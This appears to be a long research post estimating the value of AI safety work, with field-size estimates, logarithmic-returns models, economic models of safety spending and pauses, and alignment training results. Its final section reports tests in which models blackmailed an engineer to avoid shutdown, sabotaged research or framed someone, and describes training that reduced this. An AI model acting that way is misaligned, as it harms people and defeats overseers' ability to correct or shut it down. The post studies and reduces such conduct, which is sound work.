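In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He first asked how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He then asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

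Bensinger defined "enough" with an imaginary case in which ten thousand of the best researchers cooperate on safety for 200 years before anyone builds AGI, using fast digital copies of their minds so that nothing else is delayed. A respondent who answered 20% therefore thought that two million researcher-years of good work would lower the risk by about 20 percentage points, and no realistic amount of extra research could lower it by more.

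The 20-point ceiling doesn't determine how much one more researcher-year achieves. If every researcher-year contributed equally, each would avert 0.1 microdooms. If the field will do 20,000 researcher-years anyway and every doubling after that brings the same gain, the first extra year averts 2.2 microdooms. If nothing works until the effort is half complete, the first extra year averts none.

The 20-point ceiling also overstates what research alone would achieve, because some of the reduction would come from caution. One respondent pointed out that a civilisation willing to do so much research first would probably also accept slower and less competitive AI, which would by itself remove most of the risk. The result also depends heavily on who replied. The five respondents from MIRI gave a mean of 80% on the second question, while those from OpenAI gave about 21%. Bensinger had once predicted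 that at least 80% of safety researchers at the main organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%, but only 58% of the closest matching group did so on the first question. Another survey, with 75 respondents from a similar population, found a median of 10% for any kind of existential catastrophe from AI.

### Risk at different levels of effort

Christiano estimated in 2023 that the risk of AI takeover was about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it, and 15% with the effort he expected. Most decisions donors face depend on how much slightly more effort than that would reduce the risk, which is where the evidence is weakest.

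*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* argues that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding a takeover even if the field hardly grows from its present size. It uses the word "playbook" because "plan" suggests that failure is nearly certain unless several particular things go right. If success did require a long list of unlikely achievements, one more researcher would add almost nothing until most of the list was complete. But many different contributions could each slightly improve the odds if the outcome could already go either way.

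Research also lowers the risk only if developers use it. Several of Bensinger's respondents gave a much lower answer to the first question than to the second (10% against 50% in one case), and some explained that companies might ignore or badly apply a solution researchers found. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* deals with a favourable case, in which a responsible company leads the field and would slow down for several months to avoid a takeover. If a discovery helps only in such a case, and the case has a 30% chance of occurring, the discovery is worth 30% of what it would be if everyone were sure to adopt it. Such doubts may be one reason so few specialists at the 2026 Summit named technical research as an area most in need of resources.

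### From a doubling to a single researcher

Few people have any feeling for whether their own career would avert one catastrophe in a thousand or one in a billion. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, devised a method that replaces this question with three easier ones:

- How large is the total risk, allowing for the safety work that people will do anyway?
- How large will the safety field be when dangerous systems arrive?
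- What share of the bad outcomes would a field twice that size avert?

Call the answers P, N and s. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort buys the same further reduction, the next person lowers the risk by

P × s / (N × ln 2).

If the risk is 10%, the field has 5,000 researchers and doubling it would avert a tenth of the bad outcomes, the next researcher averts 2.9 microdooms. Dividing the total gain from doubling by the 5,000 added researchers gives 2.0, the average over the whole doubling.

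An online tool based on the method included a benchmark of one in ten billion. Fewer than ten billion people share whatever influence the present has over the future, so someone whose chance of averting a catastrophe is far below that should look for something better to do. The example above exceeds the benchmark by a factor of 29,000, but the benchmark is low, and work on pandemics or policy might exceed it just as easily. The tool's makers expected its answers to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude.

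The logarithm comes from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose a solution takes D researcher-years, where D lies somewhere between a and b, and every tenfold range between them is equally likely to contain it. The chance that x researcher-years are enough is

ln(x/a) / ln(b/a),

and one more year adds 1/(x × ln(b/a)). If D lies between a thousand and a million, each doubling of effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. A year added to a total of 10,000 raises the chance by about 14 in a million, and a year added to 100,000 raises it by 1.4 in a million. Cotton-Barratt argues that expected benefits often grow in roughly this way.

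*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts from complete ignorance of the scale of the problem, then accounts for the work that has failed to solve it. After x₀ researcher-years without success, the chance that the problem needs more than x researcher-years in total is (x₀/x)^α. The next researcher-year then has a chance of about α/x₀ of solving it, so the marginal value is again inversely proportional to the work already done. The estimate depends heavily on α. Doubling the total work has a 7% chance of success if α is 0.1 and a 50% chance if α is 1. The only way to estimate α is from other problems that people have solved.

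According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while their numbers grew roughly exponentially, which is some evidence that each doubling of researchers brings equal gains. But conjectures are a large collection of separate problems with no deadline, and a proof stays valid forever, whereas a technique for controlling today's AI systems may not work on the next ones. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* adds that the logarithmic rule holds only if a problem's importance and tractability stay the same as resources grow.

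The N in the formula is the field's eventual size, so timing matters. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at AI arriving in the five decades after that. His colleagues' median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that a tenth as much work in total would go into it. Multiplying 0.22, 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable. When he also assumed that work done now attracts more work later, work aimed at late AI was instead about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early AI.

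Many people now expect AGI by 2035, twenty years after 2015. On that timeline, we should expect fewer researcher-years before AGI arrives and a larger contribution from each.

### Averages mistaken for margins

A simple online model applies the logarithmic rule to the whole field. It assumes that a safety workforce of an ideal size, 100,000 people, would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having no workforce at all. A field of n people then lowers it by

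0.20 × ln n / ln 100,000,

and the next person lowers it by 0.20/(n × ln 100,000). For a field of 350, that is 0.20/(350 × 11.5), or about 49 microdooms. For a field of 2,500, it is about 7.

Raising the ideal size from 100,000 people to ten million only lowers the first answer from 49 microdooms to 35. The starting point matters more. If the 20 points were the gain from growing the field to 100,000 people from 350, rather than from nobody, the next person would avert about 100 microdooms. The formula also breaks down for very small fields, since it implies that the second person ever to work on safety averted 12,000 microdooms.

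By the same formula, the first 350 people together lower the risk by 10.2 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each, which is about six times what the next person adds. In this model the ratio of average to marginal impact is always ln n, so confusing the two causes a larger error as the field grows. At 2,500 people, the error is almost a factor of eight.

The online career estimate made this mistake before its author corrected it after a reader's comment. It divided the chance that the whole field averts a disaster by the expected number of researchers. The commenter objected that 500 people must have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have. (Under the formula above, they have 90% of it.) The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of effort removes 5–10% of the remaining risk. Another reader doubted that anyone could write down such a curve, because one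 brilliant researcher might achieve little alone but a great deal inside an organisation of a hundred. Returns would then rise before they fell.

The same online model has a second version, in which a few researchers account for most of the reduction in risk. It supposes that 350 researchers lower the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of this. The median researcher averts 31 microdooms and the one at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is 286, which is more than nine in ten researchers achieve. Someone who has no idea where they will fall should use the mean, because they might be in the top tenth, but someone who has worked in the field for several years without much success should use a lower figure.

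However, these estimates are shares of what the field has achieved, so they are again averages. If the next researcher adds a sixth of the average, as in the logarithmic version, the mean falls to about 49 microdooms and the median to about 5.

### How many people work on safety

The estimate is inversely proportional to the size of the field, which nobody knows well. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical count had grown by 21% a year, and at that rate would be close to 800 by the end of 2026.

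Those totals come from a list of organisations that do safety work, with a guess at the number of staff at each. One organisation appears on the technical list twice. A bigger problem, pointed out by readers, is that many people who research safety are in university departments or general AI teams and don't describe themselves as safety researchers.

Published papers suggest this missing group is large. One count used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, and found 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025. That is a fifteenfold rise, while the headcount only doubled. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers accepted in 2026 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Safety fellowships also expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish their programmes in 2026, although not all will stay in the field.

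Under the logarithmic model, the next person averts 22 microdooms in a field of 800, 7 in a field of 2,500 and 1.7 in a field of 10,000. But a larger count doesn't necessarily make a specialist less useful. Many of the papers concern narrow problems that may have little to do with extinction. If 2,000 people do work that has no effect on the risk, counting them lowers the average but doesn't reduce what the next useful researcher would achieve.

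### Two calculations from 2026

In April 2026, someone working on AI risk tried to estimate the value of an hour of their time. The cautious estimate assumed a 1% chance that the field lowers the risk by one percentage point, a field of 10,000 people and twenty years of work. It gave one life saved per year of work. The middle estimate assumed a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points, a field of 2,500 people and five years of work. It gave one life saved per five minutes of work. A third estimate, meant as an overestimate, counted future people up to the end of the universe and gave a number too large to compute.

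The two usable results differ by a factor of about 24,000. The assumed effect per researcher, which is 0.01 microdooms in one version and 10 in the other, accounts for a factor of 1,000. The number of years of life at stake accounts for a factor of six, and spreading the work over twenty years instead of five accounts for a factor of four. Both versions divide the field's total effect by its size, so both are averages. With the logarithmic correction, the middle version gives about 1.3 microdooms for the next researcher.

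One reader objected that most safety researchers work on making products safe, which may do little about extinction. The author replied that anyone who thought only 200 of 2,000 researchers were doing useful work could change the number. But changing only that number would multiply the estimated effect of each useful researcher by ten. The objection applies instead to the assumed effect of the whole field.

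The second calculation came from a university student choosing between safety research and earning money to give away. It was meant to be sceptical, and it put together these inputs:

- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe;
- a 5% cut in that risk for each doubling of the work ever done on safety;
- 3.6 years of work before AGI, which count as only 1.7 because beginners produce less, out of a total of 15,000 researcher-years;
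- a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have filled the job;
- about 90 billion people at stake, nearly all of them not yet born.

The calculator valued this career at $13.6 million in donations to the charities that GiveWell recommends, enough to save about 3,400 lives at roughly $4,000 each. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, the same inputs give about 0.02 microdooms, or 1,700 lives. This is half the calculator's figure, so the calculator must assume slightly more favorable returns. Counting only people alive today would divide the result by eleven.

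A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety then pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, not the 0.75% the student had attributed to it. The calculator also cited a forecast of AGI from January 2026 that Samotsvety never made. The student, who had found the sources with the help of a language model, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too and now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Other readers said that the model left out the possibility that safety research does harm, and that the natural comparison was with donating to safety research rather than to GiveWell's charities.

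| Calculation | Microdooms averted | Whose contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, field of 350 | 49 | Next person |
| Logarithmic, field of 2,500 | 7 | Next person |
| Straight line: 10 points for growing from 350 to 10,000 | 10 | Each new person |
| A few people do most of the good, field of 350 | 31 (median), 286 (mean) | Present members |
| April 2026, cautious version | 0.01 | Average member |
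| April 2026, middle version | 10 | Average member |
| Career calculator, as published | 0.02 | One beginner, 3.6 years |
| Career calculator, with a 25% risk | 0.6 | One beginner, 3.6 years |

Doubling effort is worth 1.25 percentage points (5% of 25%) in the career calculator with the corrected risk, and 1.2 in the logarithmic microdooms model. The remaining gap between 0.6 and 7 comes from the calculator's assumptions that the person has a short career, low output and a high chance of being replaceable. The replacement figure is a guess. Many safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which suggests that a typical fellow who dropped out would have a capable substitute, but an exceptional fellow might not.

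The two models' agreement on the value of a doubling is no reason for confidence, because the 20 points in one model are an assumption and the 5% in the other is the low end of a range from an online comment. That comment is apparently the same one that corrected the earlier career estimate.

### When AI does the research

All these calculations count only human researchers, but by late 2026 AI systems were doing part of the work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well these systems choose experiments. It set eight open-ended problems in AI development, including one on making models resist hostile prompts. An AI model or a human expert chose the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them on a single processor for up to 40 hours of computing. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same result. For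 leading models, this ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert.

The quality of the final results rose more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new invention, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. A more serious limit is that the models' efficiency roughly halved when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. Safety researchers seldom have a reliable way to score whether a system is aligned, so AI may speed up capabilities research before it speeds up safety research.

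How AI labour changes a human researcher's contribution depends on how the two kinds of labour combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes the two simplest possibilities. If AI adds the equivalent of 22,500 researchers to the 2,500 people in the logarithmic model, the next human is one more among 25,000 and averts 0.7 microdooms instead of 7. If AI instead makes each person ten times as productive, the total effort is the same, but the next human adds ten researchers' worth of work and still averts 7. The cheap, independent runs in *TasteVal* look more like the additive case, although computing power limits how many AI researchers anyone can run.

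Early human work could also be valuable because it steers what AI researchers do later. In the additive case, making those 22,500 AI researchers 1% more useful is like adding 225 of them, which averts about 156 microdooms. A person who made them just 0.01% more useful would avert more than twice as much as by working alongside them. They might do this by finding a way to check AI-written safety research, or by showing that a popular approach won't work. A reader of *Additive versus Multiplicative model* suggested that current research may matter mainly as training for the people who will supervise the AIs.

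Steering is worth this much only while people are better at it than AI. *TasteVal* supplies the problems, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose which ones are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by testing whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human experts. With only 92 pairs of proposals, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. In August 2026, people still had a clear advantage in judging what safety research to do.

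That advantage may not last long. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. If that is roughly right, a researcher who needs three years of training would arrive after most of the opportunity to influence AI's development had passed. A researcher who is ready now would join a field with less total work ahead of it, where each year of human effort counts for more.

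## Economic models of safety research and spending

Economists have modeled two questions that estimates of what one more researcher achieves do not answer: how much society should spend on safety, and how it should divide money, time and computing power. Some models calculate what a lower risk of extinction is worth, in money or in economic growth given up. Others describe how AI companies could turn time and computing power into safety.

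### What a lower risk is worth in money

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is ten to twenty years away, eliminating it could be worth 5–10% of GDP a year, even to people who care nothing about future generations.

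Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think a democratic government cannot base its policy on the value of the distant future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

Safety spending is unlikely to remove the whole risk, so Jones builds a model of how far it would fall. If society spends a share s of GDP each year for T years, the remaining risk is

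δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(sT).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger comes in ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

The best level of spending satisfies

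s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With rough lower bounds of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the formula gives 1.8% of GDP. The full model gives 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%.

Jones also tried ten million random combinations of inputs, with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the combinations it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Optimal spending can also fall when spending is more effective, because a smaller sum removes most of the removable risk. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of that risk instead of 50%, optimal spending falls from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP.

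These percentages are too high given the model's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but it lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. This happens because the equations count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. The table shows the optimal level of spending under the published method and with all ten years of cost included.

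| Risk with no spending | Published method | All ten years' cost included |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 1%, also counting as many future people as are alive now | 29.5% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, spending is worthwhile for the present generation only if the risk of extinction is at least about 2.4%. Above that, the best amount to spend rises quickly. Someone who estimates the risk at 5% could still justify a programme several times larger than anything governments have considered for AI.

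The answer also depends heavily on ξ, which Jones chose without data. If a tenth of a year's GDP were enough to halve the removable risk, it would be best to spend 2% of GDP a year even at an initial risk of 1%. The baseline is very pessimistic by the standards of people who work on safety. Under it, averting one microdoom would cost at least $8 billion if the United States paid alone. In the logarithmic model with a field of 2,500 people, the next researcher averts seven microdooms. If that person's career cost $20 million in salary and computing, each microdoom would cost about $3 million to avert, nearly 3,000 times less than under the baseline.

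Much of this gap arises because Jones's formula does not assume logarithmic returns, so the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth billion. The formula may describe a huge public programme reasonably well, but it is a poor guide for a donor who might pay for one more researcher. Even 1% of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, enough to employ 290,000 people at $1 million each. The field has about 800 technical researchers, so nobody could spend that much well in the first few years.

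### How much risk faster growth could justify

In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The acceptable risk was large if AI also reduced mortality, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life. Someone with 40 years left to live, who would have 80 if AI went well, could accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death without lowering their life expectancy. Extra income justifies less risk, because people who are already rich gain little from it.

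An online extension of that model, *'The AI Dilemma'*, allows society to pause AI to work on safety and the economy to grow without AI. Growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because a society that forgoes AI still gets richer. If a pause could provide the same benefits a few years later at half the risk, people should compare building AI now with building it later, rather than with never building it.

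Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and chooses between two futures. In one, AI never takes over and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the running of the economy, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back, and growth might reach 30%. But there is a probability p that the AI's goals are wrong and everyone dies at once. If W₀ is the total well-being in the first future and W₁ the total in the second when the AI is aligned, the highest risk the planner accepts is

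p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

Both totals give less weight to later years, using a discount rate. At 3% a year, the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (The paper's text has 0.0028%, but its table lists the probability as 0.0028.)

This limit depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If θ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. The 0.28% limit is for a θ of 1.5. The planner would accept a 45% risk if θ were 1, but only about 0.001% if it were 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour support them.

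The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and the size of that multiple is a less visible but equally important assumption. The published limits fit a multiple of about 47,000, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. People are then already so close to the model's ceiling on utility that further growth would barely benefit them. With θ at 1.5, one year of life is worth about 430 times what a person spends in that year. By the same formula, the planner would give up more than 99% of all future consumption to remove a 1% risk of extinction.

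Jones values about 40 years of life at $10 million, which makes each year worth only about 4.5 times what a person spends in it. The planner accepts far more risk at that value.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With a year of life worth 4.5 times annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

The 0.28% is therefore not a firm limit. But few people would accept a 20% chance that everyone dies in return for very fast growth, so the usual value of a life may be the wrong measure. Governments derive that value from the small risks people take with their own lives, for example in dangerous jobs. Growiec and Prettner point out that humanity may reasonably be more cautious about extinction than each person is about death, because a population can replace people who die but cannot recover from losing everyone. They also warn that a few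 political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to take risks may make the choice for everybody.

Discounting has an equally strong effect when extinction comes later. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that starts out aligned but cannot be corrected when its goals later go wrong. With θ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts roughly a 1.2% chance of extinction fifty years after the takeover, and even accepts certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after. At that discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up 0.28% of the value of the future, so losing it for certain is no worse than a 0.28% chance of losing everything today. With a discount rate of 0.2%, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came more than 3,500 years after the takeover.

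Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety and alignment research. Most readers who value human survival will agree that reducing the risk is worth a great deal, but to decide how much to spend, they also need to know how much a given amount of spending would reduce it.

### How time and computing power become safety

Gan models an AI company during the 18-month period of very fast progress described earlier. At full speed, the company devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

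The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the computing power it receives, and it also rises as the models that help with the research improve. If the company halves capability research's share of computing power, the research initially runs at 71% of its former pace. The 18 months lengthen only to about 22, because total computing power keeps growing.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard at any moment is the danger from existing systems plus the danger from each new advance, all multiplied by e^(−S). Adding 0.69 to S halves every later hazard. Each month S grows by

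0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/5%)],

where s is the safety share. The first half of the bracket is learning that needs no computing power of its own, such as what the company finds out by studying models that customers already use. The other half depends on safety computing power, with diminishing returns. At the usual 5% share, the company learns enough to halve the hazard about every eight months. Raising the share to 10% speeds up learning by only 21%.

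Time and computing power therefore cannot fully replace each other. To double the speed of learning, the company would have to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 45%. If it put all its computing power into safety, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast. It could instead keep the share at 5% and take twice as long, but it would then live with dangerous systems for longer.

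Gan takes the 75% risk at full speed from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives its numbers "for the sake of example". In the same example, regulation that limits the risk each company may take could lower this to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same reduction and sets the 0.086 in the formula to match. The model is therefore not evidence that safety research works this well, because Gan built that assumption into it.

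The example is rough. The AI Futures Project assumes three leading companies and converts the 40% into a limit of about 1% a month for each. If all three ran that risk for 18 months, the total would be 42%. If regulation stretched development to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total of 60%.

Gan then asks what the company could achieve if customers gave up 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth of service. Raising safety's share of computing power to a constant 14.8% lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Spending the same budget early, with more than a third of computing power going to safety at first and the share returning to 5% by the halfway point in capability, lowers it to 51%. Early spending does more because the knowledge it produces protects people for longer, and because customers lose less when computing power is still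 scarce and models are weaker.

For someone who estimates the original risk at 25%, the early policy lowers it to 14%. The cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases, but the reduction in risk in percentage points is very different.

| Risk at full speed | With early safety spending | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 21 points |
| 75% | 51% | 24 points |
| 25% | 14% | 11 points |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 points |

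The results also depend on how much a pause would help. If a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to only 50%, the early policy leaves a risk of 58%. If the pause would lower it to 30%, the policy leaves a risk of 43%.

The assumption that the danger ends with this period of fast progress, perhaps because systems still under control can help to align their successors, matters even more. Gan also considers a case where the danger continues from its level at that point and fades only as safety knowledge grows. In that case, a constant safety share of 14.8% leaves a total risk of about 99%, with 82% of the cumulative hazard coming after the 18 months. Safety spending during the transition can therefore greatly reduce the total risk only if the world is much safer afterwards.

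### When slowing research buys more safety

The extra computing power for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay allows more time for learning but also lengthens exposure to existing systems. In Gan's baseline, the first effect lowers the hazard more than five times as much as the second raises it. As a result, a percentage point taken from capability research lowers the hazard 25% more than one taken from customers.

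This advantage disappears if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes. If the rate of learning is below about 16% of the baseline, taking computing power from customers does more to lower the hazard.

Slowing research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research will no longer need at the end of the period. If customers could use all of that power at once, they would lose a lot from the delay, so a small safety programme should take its computing power from current service. If they could use none of it, slowing research would be the better choice. The two options are equally good when customers could use 63.5% of all computing power at the end of the period.

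The choice matters much more for a large safety programme. The table gives the lowest risk Gan found for each level of sacrifice when the initial risk is 75%.

| Service value customers give up | Research continues at full speed | Research may slow; customers can use the freed power | Research may slow; customers cannot use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
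| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 14.5% |

Slowing research adds almost nothing with the small budget, but with the largest, delays of about three to five months cut the remaining risk by between a third and a half. Once customers have lost most of their service, each further loss hurts them more, so drawing on research does less harm than cutting service further.

Real companies may devote more of their computing power to research than the model's 50%, which would make each percentage point of research less valuable. Gan calculates that if research's share is above 64%, the computing power for more safety work should come from research, however much customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers. If all of that were research, Anthropic should do more safety work by slowing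 its capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so research's share could be below 64%.

The AI Futures Project proposes a much larger shift. Once AI can automate software engineering, companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. They would also publish the results of the safety research. This is meant to stop them from passing off capability research as safety work, since their competitors would also benefit from anything they found.

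The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown late in the period, when the risk of going too fast is higher and more capable AI can help with alignment. In Gan's model, by contrast, the best policies put most safety spending early, and mostly slow research early too. The model assumes that better AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end but does not speed up safety research. Safety's share would rise over time relative to customers' share only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period. If AI helps safety researchers as much as capability researchers, waiting for better AI could be the better plan. Evidence on how much AI speeds up each kind of research would help a company decide when to spend.

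### What a delay buys

While economists were working on these models, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next leading model from November 2026 to January 2027. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve its security and the quality of its alignment, and that it moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that build new models to projects that include alignment.

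Progress would continue during a six-week pause in pretraining because other research would continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Waiting before using each new model for AI research would have a larger effect, because it slows the process by which AI helps to build better AI. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of fast progress would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic's chief executive has proposed as a legal requirement, would delay them by about two months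 and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

At Gan's rate of learning, two and a half extra days of safety work would lower later hazards by roughly 0.7%. For someone who puts the risk at 75%, that would reduce it to about 74.8%. For someone who puts it at 5%, it would avert about 340 microdooms. Both estimates overstate the benefit of Anthropic's delay, because they assume that every developer waits. The transfer of staff might matter more than the delay. In a field of about 800 technical researchers, even 50 more people working on alignment would be a noticeable increase if they stayed.

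Longer delays raise the question of when to stop waiting. Gan places Nick Bostrom's 2026 work on timing among studies that compare the safety gained by waiting with the danger of waiting. The inputs to Gan's model allow a simple version of this comparison, in which all developers pause at the start of the 18-month period, continue safety research at the usual pace, and then go ahead at full speed. The table shows the total risk, including the risk from existing systems during the pause.

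| Length of pause | Starting risk of 75% | Starting risk of 25% | Starting risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 2 years | 18% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 years | 8.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 years | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

In every column, the first year of the pause reduces the risk most, and each later year reduces it less. The total risk in the first column stays above about 2.7% however long the pause lasts, because of the danger from existing systems.

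The best length for a pause depends on what people lose by waiting. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and expects aligned AI to prevent nearly all of those deaths, should continue the pause only while another year lowers the extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. This assumes that any AI catastrophe would kill everyone. Under these assumptions, the best pause is five years if the starting risk is 75%, four if it is 25% and two if it is 5%. The best length varies much less than the starting risk because each year of learning removes about the same fraction of the remaining risk.

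Someone who expects AI to save fewer lives, or who also cares about future generations, should wait longer. Someone who thinks researchers can learn little about dangerous AI until they have built it should wait less, because the table assumes that a year of work on weaker systems is as useful as a year on stronger ones. If a year of alignment research lowers the risk by only one percentage point, as McAleese guesses, someone who counts only present lives would have barely enough reason to wait.

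Most of these pauses are longer than any one country could sustain alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped, so the United States alone could manage roughly the pause in the first row of the table. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

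## Measured results of safety research, and ways it could raise risk

Gan's model assumes that safety research can greatly lower the risk. No experiment can test this assumption directly, but experiments can show whether alignment methods change how AI systems behave, and some from 2026 found large changes.

### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025, researchers tested AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. The models sometimes took seriously unethical actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its models.

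Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training data, examples of an AI giving thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma, lowered the rate to about 1% with one twenty-eighth as much text as the temptation examples needed for the same result.

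The advice data also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit. By contrast, when Anthropic trained models on close copies of the test, the models did better on the test but not on audits that the training had not targeted. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

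In June 2026 OpenAI published a larger comparison, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They trained two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. For one copy, 5% of the training data was conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. That copy did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. In another run the extra conversations covered only health, and the model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming tasks.

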